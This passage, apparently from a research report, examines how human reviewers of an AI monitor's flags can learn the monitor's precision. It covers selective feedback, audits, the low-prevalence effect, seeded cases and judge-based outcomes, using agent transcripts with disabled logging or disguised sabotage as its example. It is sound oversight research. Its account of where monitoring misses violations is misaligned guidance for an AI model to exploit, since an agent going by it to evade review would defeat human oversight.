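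Biswas and colleagues point out that reliance can go wrong in three ways after feedback: a person's belief about the AI may not change, it may change too little, or it may change while the person relies on the AI as before. They did not measure how often the third happens, because they did not model beliefs and decisions together. What a company should do depends on which problem its reviewers have. Reviewers whose beliefs do not change might need totals of the outcomes they have seen, or a prompt to think about them. If their beliefs change but their decisions do not, they might need help turning an estimate into a decision, such as a reminder that any flag with more than a 2% chance of being true is worth escalating.

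### Giving reviewers the reliability directly

If people are slow to learn a monitor's reliability from outcomes, a company could tell them. Dzindolet and colleagues cite research in which publicizing an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm because it has been wrong before. But the students who were told that their aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time did not use it accordingly. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that this may be because the students got the figure only early on, and that reminders throughout the task, such as feedback after every trial, might have worked better.

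A stated precision of 8% could also lead reviewers to dismiss flags they should escalate, unless the company also told them the threshold for escalation.

Confidence scores add information about each case. Fregosi and colleagues tested them with 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers called a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

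Participants paid attention to the labels. When the AI was right but its confidence was low, those who had started with a wrong answer usually didn't correct it. They were also more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI's confidence was high.

The 20-point gain is probably more than a real monitor's confidence scores could achieve. Every participant saw both kinds of label, and the researchers classified each label by whether it fit the answer. A monitor that is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but still wrong on a fifth of them. If those cases were labeled "high", this experiment would count all the wrong ones as miscalibrated. The results therefore compare cases in which confidence helped people with cases in which it misled them, rather than comparing a monitor that has good scores with one that has bad scores.

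Labels such as "high confidence" can also mislead reviewers when violations are rare. In the running example, the most reliable flags are about logging, and only 42% of those are true. A monitor might reasonably label them "high confidence" because they are five times as likely to be true as the average flag, but a reviewer could take the label to mean that they are almost certainly violations. The label "about 4 in 10 flags like this are true" would avoid the confusion, as long as someone kept the figure up to date.

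Other remedies try to make people think harder about advice without telling them how reliable it is. Bo and colleagues tested three of them with 400 people, who answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice. Another saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. A third saw an argument or calculation and had to work out the recommended answer from it. A control group saw the plain advice.

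Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as a ratio:

appropriate reliance = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed.

Suppose people follow 60% of helpful advice and 40% of harmful advice, a ratio of 1.5. If an intervention makes them more sceptical of all advice, so that they follow 45% of helpful advice and 30% of harmful advice, they will overrely less often. But the ratio will still be 1.5, because they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

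On the admission questions, the highlighting and the hidden answer significantly reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. No intervention improved the ratio on the jars, and none made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

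The disclaimer's success may have been luck. The result was only just significant, and the researchers tested many differences without adjusting for the number of tests. The disclaimer was also the same for good and bad advice, so it could probably help people tell the two apart only by prompting them to check the reasoning more carefully. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore such a message over time, and a reviewer who saw it on every flag would have many chances to do so.

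## Outcomes that reviewers never see

In most of the experiments described so far, people who got outcome feedback learned the truth about every case, whatever they had decided. Reviewers will seldom find out whether a flag they dismissed was true, because that usually takes an investigation, and a company investigates only the flags that someone escalates. Reviewers also never see unflagged transcripts. Researchers call such feedback selective or conditional, because whether people learn an outcome depends on what they decide.

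### What 200 escalations can teach

Suppose a reviewer escalates the 200 most suspicious of the 1,089 flags in the running example, including 80 of the 90 true ones. The reviewer learns that 40% of the escalated flags were true, although only 8.3% of all flags are. The other 10 violations are among the 889 dismissed flags, where nobody will find them. The table shows one way the two kinds of flag could produce these totals.

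| | Flags | Escalated | Violations found | Precision among escalated flags | Precision if all dismissed flags count as harmless | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 189 | 160 | 76 | 48% | 40% | 42% |
| Network | 900 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| All | 1,089 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 7.3% | 8.3% |

The 40% is misleading partly because the reviewer sees outcomes for a different mix of flags from the one the monitor raised. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyzes the same problem in AI systems that choose which actions to carry out and then learn only from those actions. Applied to flags, its formula is

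share of outcomes seen ∝ share of flags × chance of escalation.

The reviewer escalates 85% of the logging flags but only 4% of the network flags, so logging flags account for 80% of the outcomes despite being only 17% of the queue. In the worst case the paper describes, the system gives an option a low score and then never tries it, so it never corrects the score.

The reviewer could instead assume that every dismissed flag was harmless. That gives an overall precision of 7.3%, which is close to the truth, but only because this reviewer is good at picking out violations. A reviewer who escalated 200 flags at random would find 16 or 17 violations and, making the same assumption, would estimate the monitor's precision at 1.5%. That is below the 2% at which escalation becomes worthwhile in the running example, so the second reviewer might wrongly conclude that no flag is worth escalating.

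Companies could make the same mistake when they retrain a monitor. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that an algorithm can inherit people's bias if its developers assume a zero outcome for everyone those people did not select. If a company trains its monitor to treat dismissed flags as harmless, the monitor could stop flagging the violations that reviewers tend to overlook.

The reviewer also cannot tell how many violations they dismissed. They would have found the same 80 violations in 200 escalations if the dismissed flags had contained 100 violations instead of 10. Then they would have caught 44% of the flagged violations instead of 89%, and 11% of the dismissed flags would have been correct.

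Even so, a reviewer can learn something about compliance from the escalated flags. The least suspicious of them are a rough guide to the flags the reviewer almost escalated. If 2 of the 50 least suspicious escalations (4%) turned out to be violations, the reviewer should escalate a few more flags next time, and keep increasing the number until the share falls to about 2%.

This works only as well as the reviewer's sense of what is suspicious. In the table, 4 of the 29 dismissed logging flags (14%) are true, a higher share than among the escalated network flags. The reviewer should have escalated all 29, but nothing they see reveals the mistake.

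Reliance on silence is a different matter, because none of the 200 outcomes is about an unflagged transcript.

### Confidence without accuracy

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are very confident in judgements that research had found to be poor. Part of their answer was that people usually don't see what would have happened if they had decided the other way. An employer, for example, does not find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

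The outcomes that people do see can look good for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. If 80% of applicants would do well in a job, an employer who chose among them by tossing a coin would see about 80% of the new employees succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined the base rate, the accuracy of a person's judgement, the share of cases the person selects and the effects of selection itself. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident and stay that way.

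A reviewer who escalated logging flags at random would be right 42% of the time, five times the average for the queue, and might credit their own judgment for the monitor's accuracy. The false confidence described by the model is less likely to come from escalating network flags, since most of those escalations would turn out to be wrong. It is more likely to build up about dismissals, because reviewers never see an outcome that contradicts them.

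Acting on a judgement can also change the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, imagine a waiter who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions will come true even if he has no talent for prediction.

Escalating a past transcript may change whether the company records a violation, even though it can't change whether the transcript contains one. Investigators who know that a reviewer escalated a transcript might search it more thoroughly, or record a doubtful case as a violation. A company could guard against this by also sending investigators some dismissed flags, without telling them which ones the reviewer escalated.

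The waiter could test himself by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. But he would lose money if his judgement was sound, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this dilemma would choose to learn. A reviewer could run an equivalent test by escalating some flags that seem harmless, but this would use up investigators' time.

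*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) mathematically models a decision maker who never runs such tests. This person supervises a machine that recommends, for instance, whether to perform a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, they focus on making the best choice for the current case, and they find out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. In some conditions, they never settle whether the machine is better and keep overruling it regularly, though they never ignore it completely. In others, they may come to believe that the machine is better when it is not.

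ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out that people who keep overriding an algorithm therefore may not be averse to algorithms, but may have had no chance to learn how good it is. The result comes from a model, so it shows that this can happen to someone who updates beliefs sensibly, but not how often it happens to real supervisors.

Selective feedback can distort reviewers' beliefs even if they escalate less often rather than stopping altogether, as they do in the trust–reliance loop. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that a bias remains even if a bad impression only leads people to collect less evidence.

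Suppose half of a monitor's flags are true, and each reviewer starts by escalating one. Reviewers whose first flag is true escalate nine more, while those whose first flag is false escalate one more. On average, the first group ends with 5.5 true flags out of 10, or 55%, and the second with 0.5 out of 2, or 25%. The average estimate across all reviewers is therefore 40%, although everyone counted correctly and the monitor's precision is 50%. The average is too low because reviewers whose first flag was false see too few further outcomes to offset it.

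This bias makes reviewers underrate the monitor, whereas escalating only the most suspicious flags makes them overrate it. The two effects may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### How people fill in missing outcomes

Experiments on selective feedback have been more encouraging than the theory. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found that selective feedback did not impair performance. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes the experiment's design. The 64 participants predicted whether companies would be profitable from four numerical cues, the strongest of which counted four times as much as the weakest. Half of the companies were profitable. One group learned the outcome for each of 120 companies. The other group went through 240 companies and learned the outcome only for those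 they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more without feedback.

Elwin and colleagues concluded that people fill in the outcomes they don't see from what they know about the task, so they remember a rejected company as unprofitable. The researchers call this constructivist coding. Constructivist coding predicted that people with selective feedback would select 34% of companies in the test, and they selected 33%. The group with full feedback selected 52%.

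The low selection rate is a concern for flag review that the reassuring overall performance does not outweigh. Someone who selects 33% of companies when half are profitable must miss at least a third of the profitable ones. That may do little harm when both kinds of mistake count the same, but it would be a serious failing if a miss were 50 times as bad as a needless selection. The group with selective feedback also had twice as many training cases, so the experiment does not show that people learn as much per case when some outcomes are missing.

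Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation to show how this caution could develop. The simulated person gives each case a suspicion level *x* and selects it if *x* is above a threshold. After a mistake, the threshold moves towards the case that caused it:

new threshold = old threshold + (*x* − old threshold) / *τ*,

where a larger *τ* means slower learning. With full feedback, needless selections raise the threshold and misses lower it, and in the simulation the two forces balanced near the best possible threshold. If the person sees outcomes only for selected cases and assumes that every rejection was correct, nothing lowers the threshold. It keeps rising, and the person selects fewer and fewer cases.

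The simulation matched the 33% selection rate for many combinations of skill, learning speed and confidence in unseen rejections. In all of them, people underestimated how many of their rejections were mistakes. Because many combinations fit this one number equally well, the match is weak evidence for any one of them. A reviewer who learned this way would become stricter about escalating after each of the 120 needless escalations in the running example, and would not learn of any misses that could offset this.

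People differ in how they treat missing outcomes. In more recent experiments, many participants seemed to judge new cases by comparing them with remembered ones, and most of these assumed negative outcomes for cases they had rejected. Almost as many seemed to account for how their own choices had filtered what they saw. Comparing new cases with remembered ones was more common when people were less sure how the task worked, as new reviewers probably are.

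An experiment that conspicuously withholds outcomes may also prompt people to think about them. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, suggests that it may not occur to people that the evidence they see has been selected, so they never ask what is missing. A reviewer who gets a weekly list of confirmed violations might not wonder about the flags left off it.

### Whether people still learn when violations are rare

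Two experiments tested conditional feedback at lower base rates. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) used base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. People did best with full feedback, but after 300 learning trials those who saw outcomes only for selected cases did nearly as well. At the two higher base rates they selected too few cases, as constructivist coding predicts. At 20% they selected about as many as people with full feedback, although they took longer to reach that level.

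Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower (2018), in *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, tested base rates as low as 10% in a task modelled on airport security. Participants with conditional feedback found out about a passenger only by searching them. Full feedback was again better, but only slightly. At the 10% base rate, people with conditional feedback searched more passengers than people with full feedback, apparently because they were exploring. Constructivist coding does not explain this, and Holzworth and colleagues think there may be no single explanation for the effects of the base rate. People did worse with either kind of feedback when the cues were less reliable.

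Of the flags that reviewers see, 8.3% are true, which is close to the 10% that Holzworth and colleagues tested, even though the overall base rate of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times lower than any in these experiments. Their results therefore give some reason to think that reviewers could learn a reasonable level of compliance from their own escalations, if they are as willing to explore as those participants were. Learning might still take a long time for uncommon kinds of violation. Among 300 flags, about 25 would be true, and only about 3 of those would concern network connections.

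The results do not carry over to unflagged transcripts. About 1 in 9,900 of those contains a violation, so a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one. Participants in the airport experiment could also search any passenger, whereas a reviewer who wanted to explore could escalate only transcripts that the monitor had queued.

### Random audits

A company can collect the missing outcomes by investigating a random sample of dismissed flags and unflagged transcripts. Lenders similarly never find out whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes ways to gather outcomes for such groups through deliberate exploration. Auditing a transcript is easier than making a risky loan, because the transcript already exists and the audit need not change how the company treats the agent.

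Statistical corrections can't easily replace an audit. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard methods for correcting a biased sample often fail when past decisions have hidden some of the outcomes, even if the records include everything that influenced those decisions. These methods usually give extra weight to underrepresented cases, which is impossible if reviewers never escalate a certain kind of flag, because the sample then contains no cases of that kind.

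*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that together allow a single estimate rather than a range. First, every kind of case must have some minimum chance of having its outcome seen. Second, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is seen must be unrelated to what it is. Judges' decisions can break the second assumption, because a judge may notice things in court that the records leave out. A reviewer can likewise react to something in a transcript that no database field captures. Choosing audit cases at random satisfies both assumptions, as long as every case has a chance of being drawn.

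The time needed to find a missed violation depends greatly on where the company looks. The 889 dismissed flags include 10 violations, so auditors would read about 89 flags for each violation they found. If they read all 29 dismissed logging flags, they would find 4 violations and could tell the reviewer to escalate that kind of flag more often. Among unflagged transcripts, they would read about 9,900 for each violation, which would take 825 hours at five minutes per transcript.

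Even that figure is too low if the auditors make mistakes. If they found 10% of harmless transcripts suspicious, they would raise about 990 false suspicions for every real miss, and someone would have to investigate each one.

Audits of unflagged transcripts can still be worthwhile, because a company may learn something even if they find no violations. If the monitor had missed 910 violations, there would be less than a 5% chance that 330 randomly chosen transcripts were all clean. So a clean sample of that size is good evidence that the monitor missed fewer than 910. Showing that a monitor is good takes far more reading. Even after 1,000 clean transcripts, the company could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 300 missed violations, so the monitor might still have caught just 23% of all violations.

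Reviewers should see the sample size along with the result, as in "no misses in 1,000 audited transcripts." "No misses" alone could lead them to trust the absence of a flag more than the evidence justifies.

### Sampling the riskier cases more often

A company can find more misses by auditing riskier cases at a higher rate. Accountants do something similar. Nielsen notes in *Estimating the density in a subgroup with imputed subgroup indicators* that auditors often choose financial records by dollar amount or because they look flawed, so the flawed records they find may not be typical. Appeals in content moderation also bring back some closed cases, but only those that people choose to appeal.

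Suppose the 2,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest monitor scores contain 6 of the 10 misses, and the other 96,911 contain 4. If each high-scoring transcript has a 50% chance of being audited and each of the others has a 1% chance, the company would read about 1,970 transcripts and find 3 misses on average, compared with 0.2 in a simple random sample of the same size.

Those 3 misses would be very misleading without a correction. If the company applied the miss rate in the sample to all 98,911 unflagged transcripts, it would estimate about 150 misses instead of 10. The usual remedy is to count each miss in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

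estimated number of misses = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the misses found.

Each miss among the high-scoring transcripts counts as 2, and each miss among the others counts as 100. The estimate then averages 3 × 2 + 0.04 × 100 = 10, which is correct.

Any single audit could be far off, though. In about 24 audits out of 25, the company would find no misses among the low-scoring transcripts and would probably estimate around 6 in total. In the remaining one, it would usually find one miss among them and estimate about 106 in total. The standard deviation of the estimate is 20 misses, only slightly better than the 22 from a simple random sample. In this example, risk-weighted sampling is much better at finding misses to show reviewers than at estimating the total.

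A company could reduce the large weights by auditing low-scoring transcripts more often, but reviewers would then read more transcripts for each miss they found. Skipping low-scoring transcripts would make the estimate more stable, but it would always leave out the 4 misses among them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* treats the right minimum chance of selection as an open question, particularly when the system and the cases it handles keep changing.

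Agreement among experts might stand in for some of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the outcome as known in cases where experts consistently make the same decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this kind in simulations where outcomes were available only for the cases that staff chose to follow up, as at child-maltreatment hotlines. The method did better than the alternatives in every simulation except the one representing its known failure mode.

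For flags, this could save auditors from rereading hundreds of routine clean-ups that every reviewer would dismiss. But if all the reviewers overlook the same disguised sabotage, the company would record their mistake as if it were a known outcome. It would therefore still need to audit some of the flags on which all its reviewers agree.

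## Rare, late or disputed outcomes, and monitors that change

Random audits can supply outcomes that reviewers would otherwise never see, but reviewers learn very little from each outcome when few flags are correct. A reviewer of rare violations may need hundreds of outcomes, and the monitor may change before they all arrive.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a reviewer believes that 8% of a monitor's flags are true, but the real figure has fallen to 4%. Statisticians usually plan a test to have a 5% chance of reporting a change that has not happened and an 80% chance of detecting one that has. If *p*₀ is the old precision and *p*₁ the new one, the number of flags with known outcomes that the test needs is about

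*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

Detecting a fall in precision from 8% to 4% takes (0.532 + 0.165)² / 0.0016, or about 300 flags. About 24 of them would be true if precision were still 8%, and about 12 if it had fallen to 4%. At 20 outcomes a week, the reviewer would wait about 15 weeks. Comparing two monitors when neither precision is known takes about 550 flags from each.

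Some reviewers don't need to know whether the monitor's precision is 8% or 4%. Both figures are above the 2% threshold for escalation in the running example, so a reviewer with no time to read the transcripts should escalate every flag either way. The difference matters for a reviewer who reads the transcripts and is right about 70% of violations and 70% of harmless cases. If they find no violation in a transcript, the chance that there is one is 3.6% at 8% precision and 1.8% at 4%, so they should escalate in the first case and dismiss in the second.

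The number of outcomes needed also varies greatly between kinds of flag. In the running example, 42% of logging flags are true, and a dozen outcomes would almost certainly show that they are worth escalating. Only 1.1% of network flags are true, and it would take about 1,800 outcomes to show that this is below the 2% threshold. That is twice as many network flags as the monitor raises in 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers can therefore learn from feedback which flags are worth escalating much faster than they can learn which are safe to ignore.

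### Long memories and short ones

People rarely keep an exact tally of hundreds of flags. The updating rule introduced earlier, in which an estimate moves a fraction *k* of the way towards each new outcome, is more realistic. Under this rule, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true precision instead of settling on it, because each new outcome pushes it up or down.

Each update keeps a share 1 − *k* of the old estimate and adds a share *k* of the new outcome. If the variance of the estimate is *V* and the precision *p* stays the same, then in the long run

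*V* = (1 − *k*)² × *V* + *k*² × *p*(1 − *p*),

which gives

*V* = *k* / (2 − *k*) × *p*(1 − *p*).

A plain average of *N* outcomes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*, so the rule's estimate varies about as much as an average of the last (2 − *k*) / *k* outcomes. The table applies this to a monitor with 8% precision.

| Learning rate *k* | Variance | Typical error | As precise as an average of | Outcomes to close half the gap after a change | Outcomes to close 90% of it |
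|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0039 | 6.2 points | 19 outcomes | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037 | 1.9 points | 199 outcomes | 69 | 229 |

With a rate of 0.1, the estimate's typical error is larger than the drop from 8% to 4% that the reviewer is trying to notice. A rate of 0.01 would make the drop visible, but only after a long delay. Matching the precision of an average of 300 outcomes would require a rate of about 0.007, and the estimate would then need about 100 outcomes to move halfway to a new value.

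### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group found the effect again in 2007, when people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of baggage.

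*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated, but its direction was very consistent.

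Outcome feedback seems to make the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. The difference was about one standard deviation, although the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 1.9. The experiments also differed in other ways, so studies that deliberately varied the feedback provide better evidence.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked people whether coloured dots were blue. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the next 400 were, and participants were not warned of the change. The 51 participants included in the analysis did the task once with feedback after every dot and once without feedback. As blue dots became rarer, participants became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when they received feedback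 and more willing when they did not.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and correct for this. People without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and start answering "yes" more often. Those who started with feedback seemed to keep their stricter standard after it stopped.

A similar contrast appears when people search for a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a T among Ls, with a T present in 80% or 20% of the displays. With feedback, they missed more targets when targets were rare. In a second experiment without feedback, they missed no more than before but raised more false alarms.

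Becoming stricter is not always a mistake. If *b* is the share of cases in front of the reviewer that are violations, the evidence from reading a case justifies escalation when its likelihood ratio is above

(1 − *b*) / *b* × *C_F* / *C_M*.

If half of the cases are violations and both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 1. If only 8.3% are violations, it rises to 11, so reviewers who want to be right as often as possible should require much stronger evidence before escalating. But if a missed violation is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold at that same rate is 0.22, and reviewers should escalate even when the evidence slightly favours innocence. Reviewers who are told only whether each decision was right or wrong could therefore learn a threshold 50 times too high. A company could instead report each mistake as a loss of points, with 50 for a missed violation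 and 1 for a needless escalation.

Totals might also cause less of this shift than feedback on every case. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only after a block of trials, but all six estimates came from one publication. They also describe experiments that made people less strict by telling them they had missed more than they had. In a simulated mammography task, the effect was so strong that people became too ready to report cancer. Exaggerated feedback may reduce misses, but it gives people a false picture of their own errors, so a company that used it could not expect well-calibrated reviewers.

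People are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer may get used to the common kinds of violation and overlook a kind that turns up once a year.

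### Bursts and seeded cases

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. This method placed a short burst of trials with common targets and feedback among longer blocks with rare targets and no feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

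Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports on a later study of newly trained airport screeners. They did better during a set of images with many threats, and the improvement carried over to the next set, in which threats were rare again. This is evidence that the benefit outlasts the high-threat set, but not that it lasts for weeks.

The extra targets can also be scattered among the real cases. Cases with known answers placed this way are called seeded cases. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared the two methods with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. Each block had 250 real displays without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. One group also saw a burst of 50 displays, half with a T. The other also saw 50 displays spread throughout the block, all with a T. Both groups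 got feedback on the extra displays, and both found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

Seeding helped only with targets like the seeded ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every seeded target was of one kind, they got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the seeded displays, which may explain this result. If a company seeds only transcripts about disabled logging, its reviewers may not get better at spotting sabotaged code.

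The fourth experiment tested whether the benefit came from the feedback or from the extra targets. Seeding extra targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 69% to 74%, and the improvement did not depend significantly on whether they got feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because it ensures that people see the targets they missed.

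This suggests that seeded cases work by distorting people's idea of the base rate, which is a common objection to using them. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the scattered seeds raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If a company added 100 seeded violations to the 1,089 flags in the running example, 16% of the queue would be violations instead of 8.3%. Reviewers who had become too strict might then escalate more of the real violations, but they would also come to think the monitor was about twice as precise as it is.

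The company could avoid this by also seeding false flags with known answers, in the right proportion. For 100 seeded violations it would need about 1,100 false flags, which would more than double the queue. It could instead tell reviewers after each decision whether the case was seeded, and leave seeded cases out of the monitor's totals, which would add less work. The company can use seeded cases to measure how well reviewers judge violations, but not how often real flags are true, because it chose the mix.

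### What airports have learned from seeding

Airports have used seeded cases for many years, through a system called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the image was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

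In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these seeded images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected threats into 2.9% of bags. To find out how many seeded images an airport needs to tell good screeners from poor ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance.

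In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test has reliability *r* and the airport makes it *m* times as long, its reliability becomes

*mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score affects someone's job, requires about 360 images, almost four times as many as a reliability of 0.7. By the last half-year, screeners were catching so many of the images that their scores were hard to tell apart, and even 0.7 required 189 images.

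The scores did predict performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners caught the items 79% of the time. A screener whose score on seeded images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

It is less clear whether seeding made the screeners better. Their hit rate on seeded images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from seeing the same images repeatedly. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting seeded scans did not improve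 sensitivity over having two people read each scan. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader gives every cancer another chance of being found.

Some seeded images are also easy to recognise as fake. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could make the system less effective. If a reviewer caught a third of the seeded transcripts by recognising them as fake, and caught only 60% of the others, the company would measure a hit rate of 73% and overrate the reviewer. Reviewers told that figure would overrate themselves too.

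If staff prepare images of whole bags in advance, instead of projecting a threat into the image of a passenger's bag, they can remove unrealistic images before screeners see them. They can also include harmless bags to measure false alarms. For AI review, the equivalent would be a complete transcript of an agent set up to misbehave, instead of a real transcript with a harmful action pasted into it.

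Even when planted violations are realistic, a reviewer who has never found any other kind might stop expecting real ones. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may similarly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that no image was projected.

### Outcomes that arrive late

An investigation can take weeks, so the outcomes a reviewer receives today reflect how the monitor performed when it raised those flags. If a reviewer gets 20 outcomes a week, each ten weeks after its flag, then when the monitor changes, the reviewer will receive 200 more outcomes from the old version before the first from the new one.

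Delay can also bias what reviewers learn, because some outcomes arrive sooner than others. Suppose a reviewer escalates 200 flags, of which 80 are true. Within a month, investigators clear all 120 false flags but confirm only 40 of the true ones. The reviewer has then seen 160 outcomes and would conclude that 25% of the escalated flags were true instead of 40%. To prevent this, the company could hold back each month's totals until it has resolved every flag from that month, although the reviewer would have to wait for the slowest investigation.

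Late feedback may still teach people things they can put into words. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that delay disrupts implicit learning, in which people pick up a habit without being aware of it, but leaves explicit learning intact. A reviewer could therefore still learn from a late report that network flags are rarely true, but might not develop a feel for which transcripts are suspicious. The same evidence gives some reason to hope that late feedback would not make reviewers as strict as immediate feedback does, since Caruso and colleagues suspect that the low-prevalence effect comes from implicit learning.

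### When the truth is someone's judgement

When investigators cannot establish what an AI agent was doing, the "outcome" given as feedback may be the opinion of a senior reviewer, a panel or another AI. A reviewer who gets a senior colleague's opinions as feedback learns to predict those opinions, including the mistaken ones.

Even a good judge can make a monitor look much better than it is when most flags are false. If the judge confirms a share *s* of true flags and correctly clears a share *t* of false ones, then

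reported precision = *s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*).

The table applies this to the 1,089 flags in the running example, of which 90 are true.

| Source of the outcome | Reported precision | Share of "confirmed" violations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect investigation | 8.3% | 100% |
| One judge who is right 90% of the time | 17% | 45% |
| Majority of three such judges, with unrelated errors | 11% | 76% |
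| An AI judge that is right 94% of the time | 13% | 59% |
| A judge who confirms 90% of true flags but also 60% of false ones | 62% | 12% |

The last row describes a judge who shares the monitor's errors, like the reviewer in the earlier example. An AI judge built on the same model as the monitor might make the same errors. Reviewers who took its verdicts as the truth would learn to trust the monitor far too much, and more feedback would only make them more confident.

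If the company knows *s* and *t*, it can correct the total:

*p* = (reported precision + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

For the AI judge that is right 94% of the time, this gives (0.133 − 0.06) / 0.88, or 8.3%. To find *s* and *t*, the company needs some flags that it has independently confirmed to be true or false. The correction fixes only the overall rate, so reviewers would still receive wrong verdicts on individual cases.

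Panels reduce these errors if their members judge independently. Counting only unanimous verdicts as outcomes would reduce them further, but reviewers would get no feedback on the cases that divided the panel, which are probably the ones they most need to learn about.

One recent experiment replaced true answers with an AI's. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The "true" answers were the unanimous opinion of three specialists. Participants saw the true answer after each of the first 100 cells. For the next 100, they saw the prediction of an AI that they knew was about 94% accurate. In the final test, they saw neither.

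Participants saw the same AI's predictions in one of three forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

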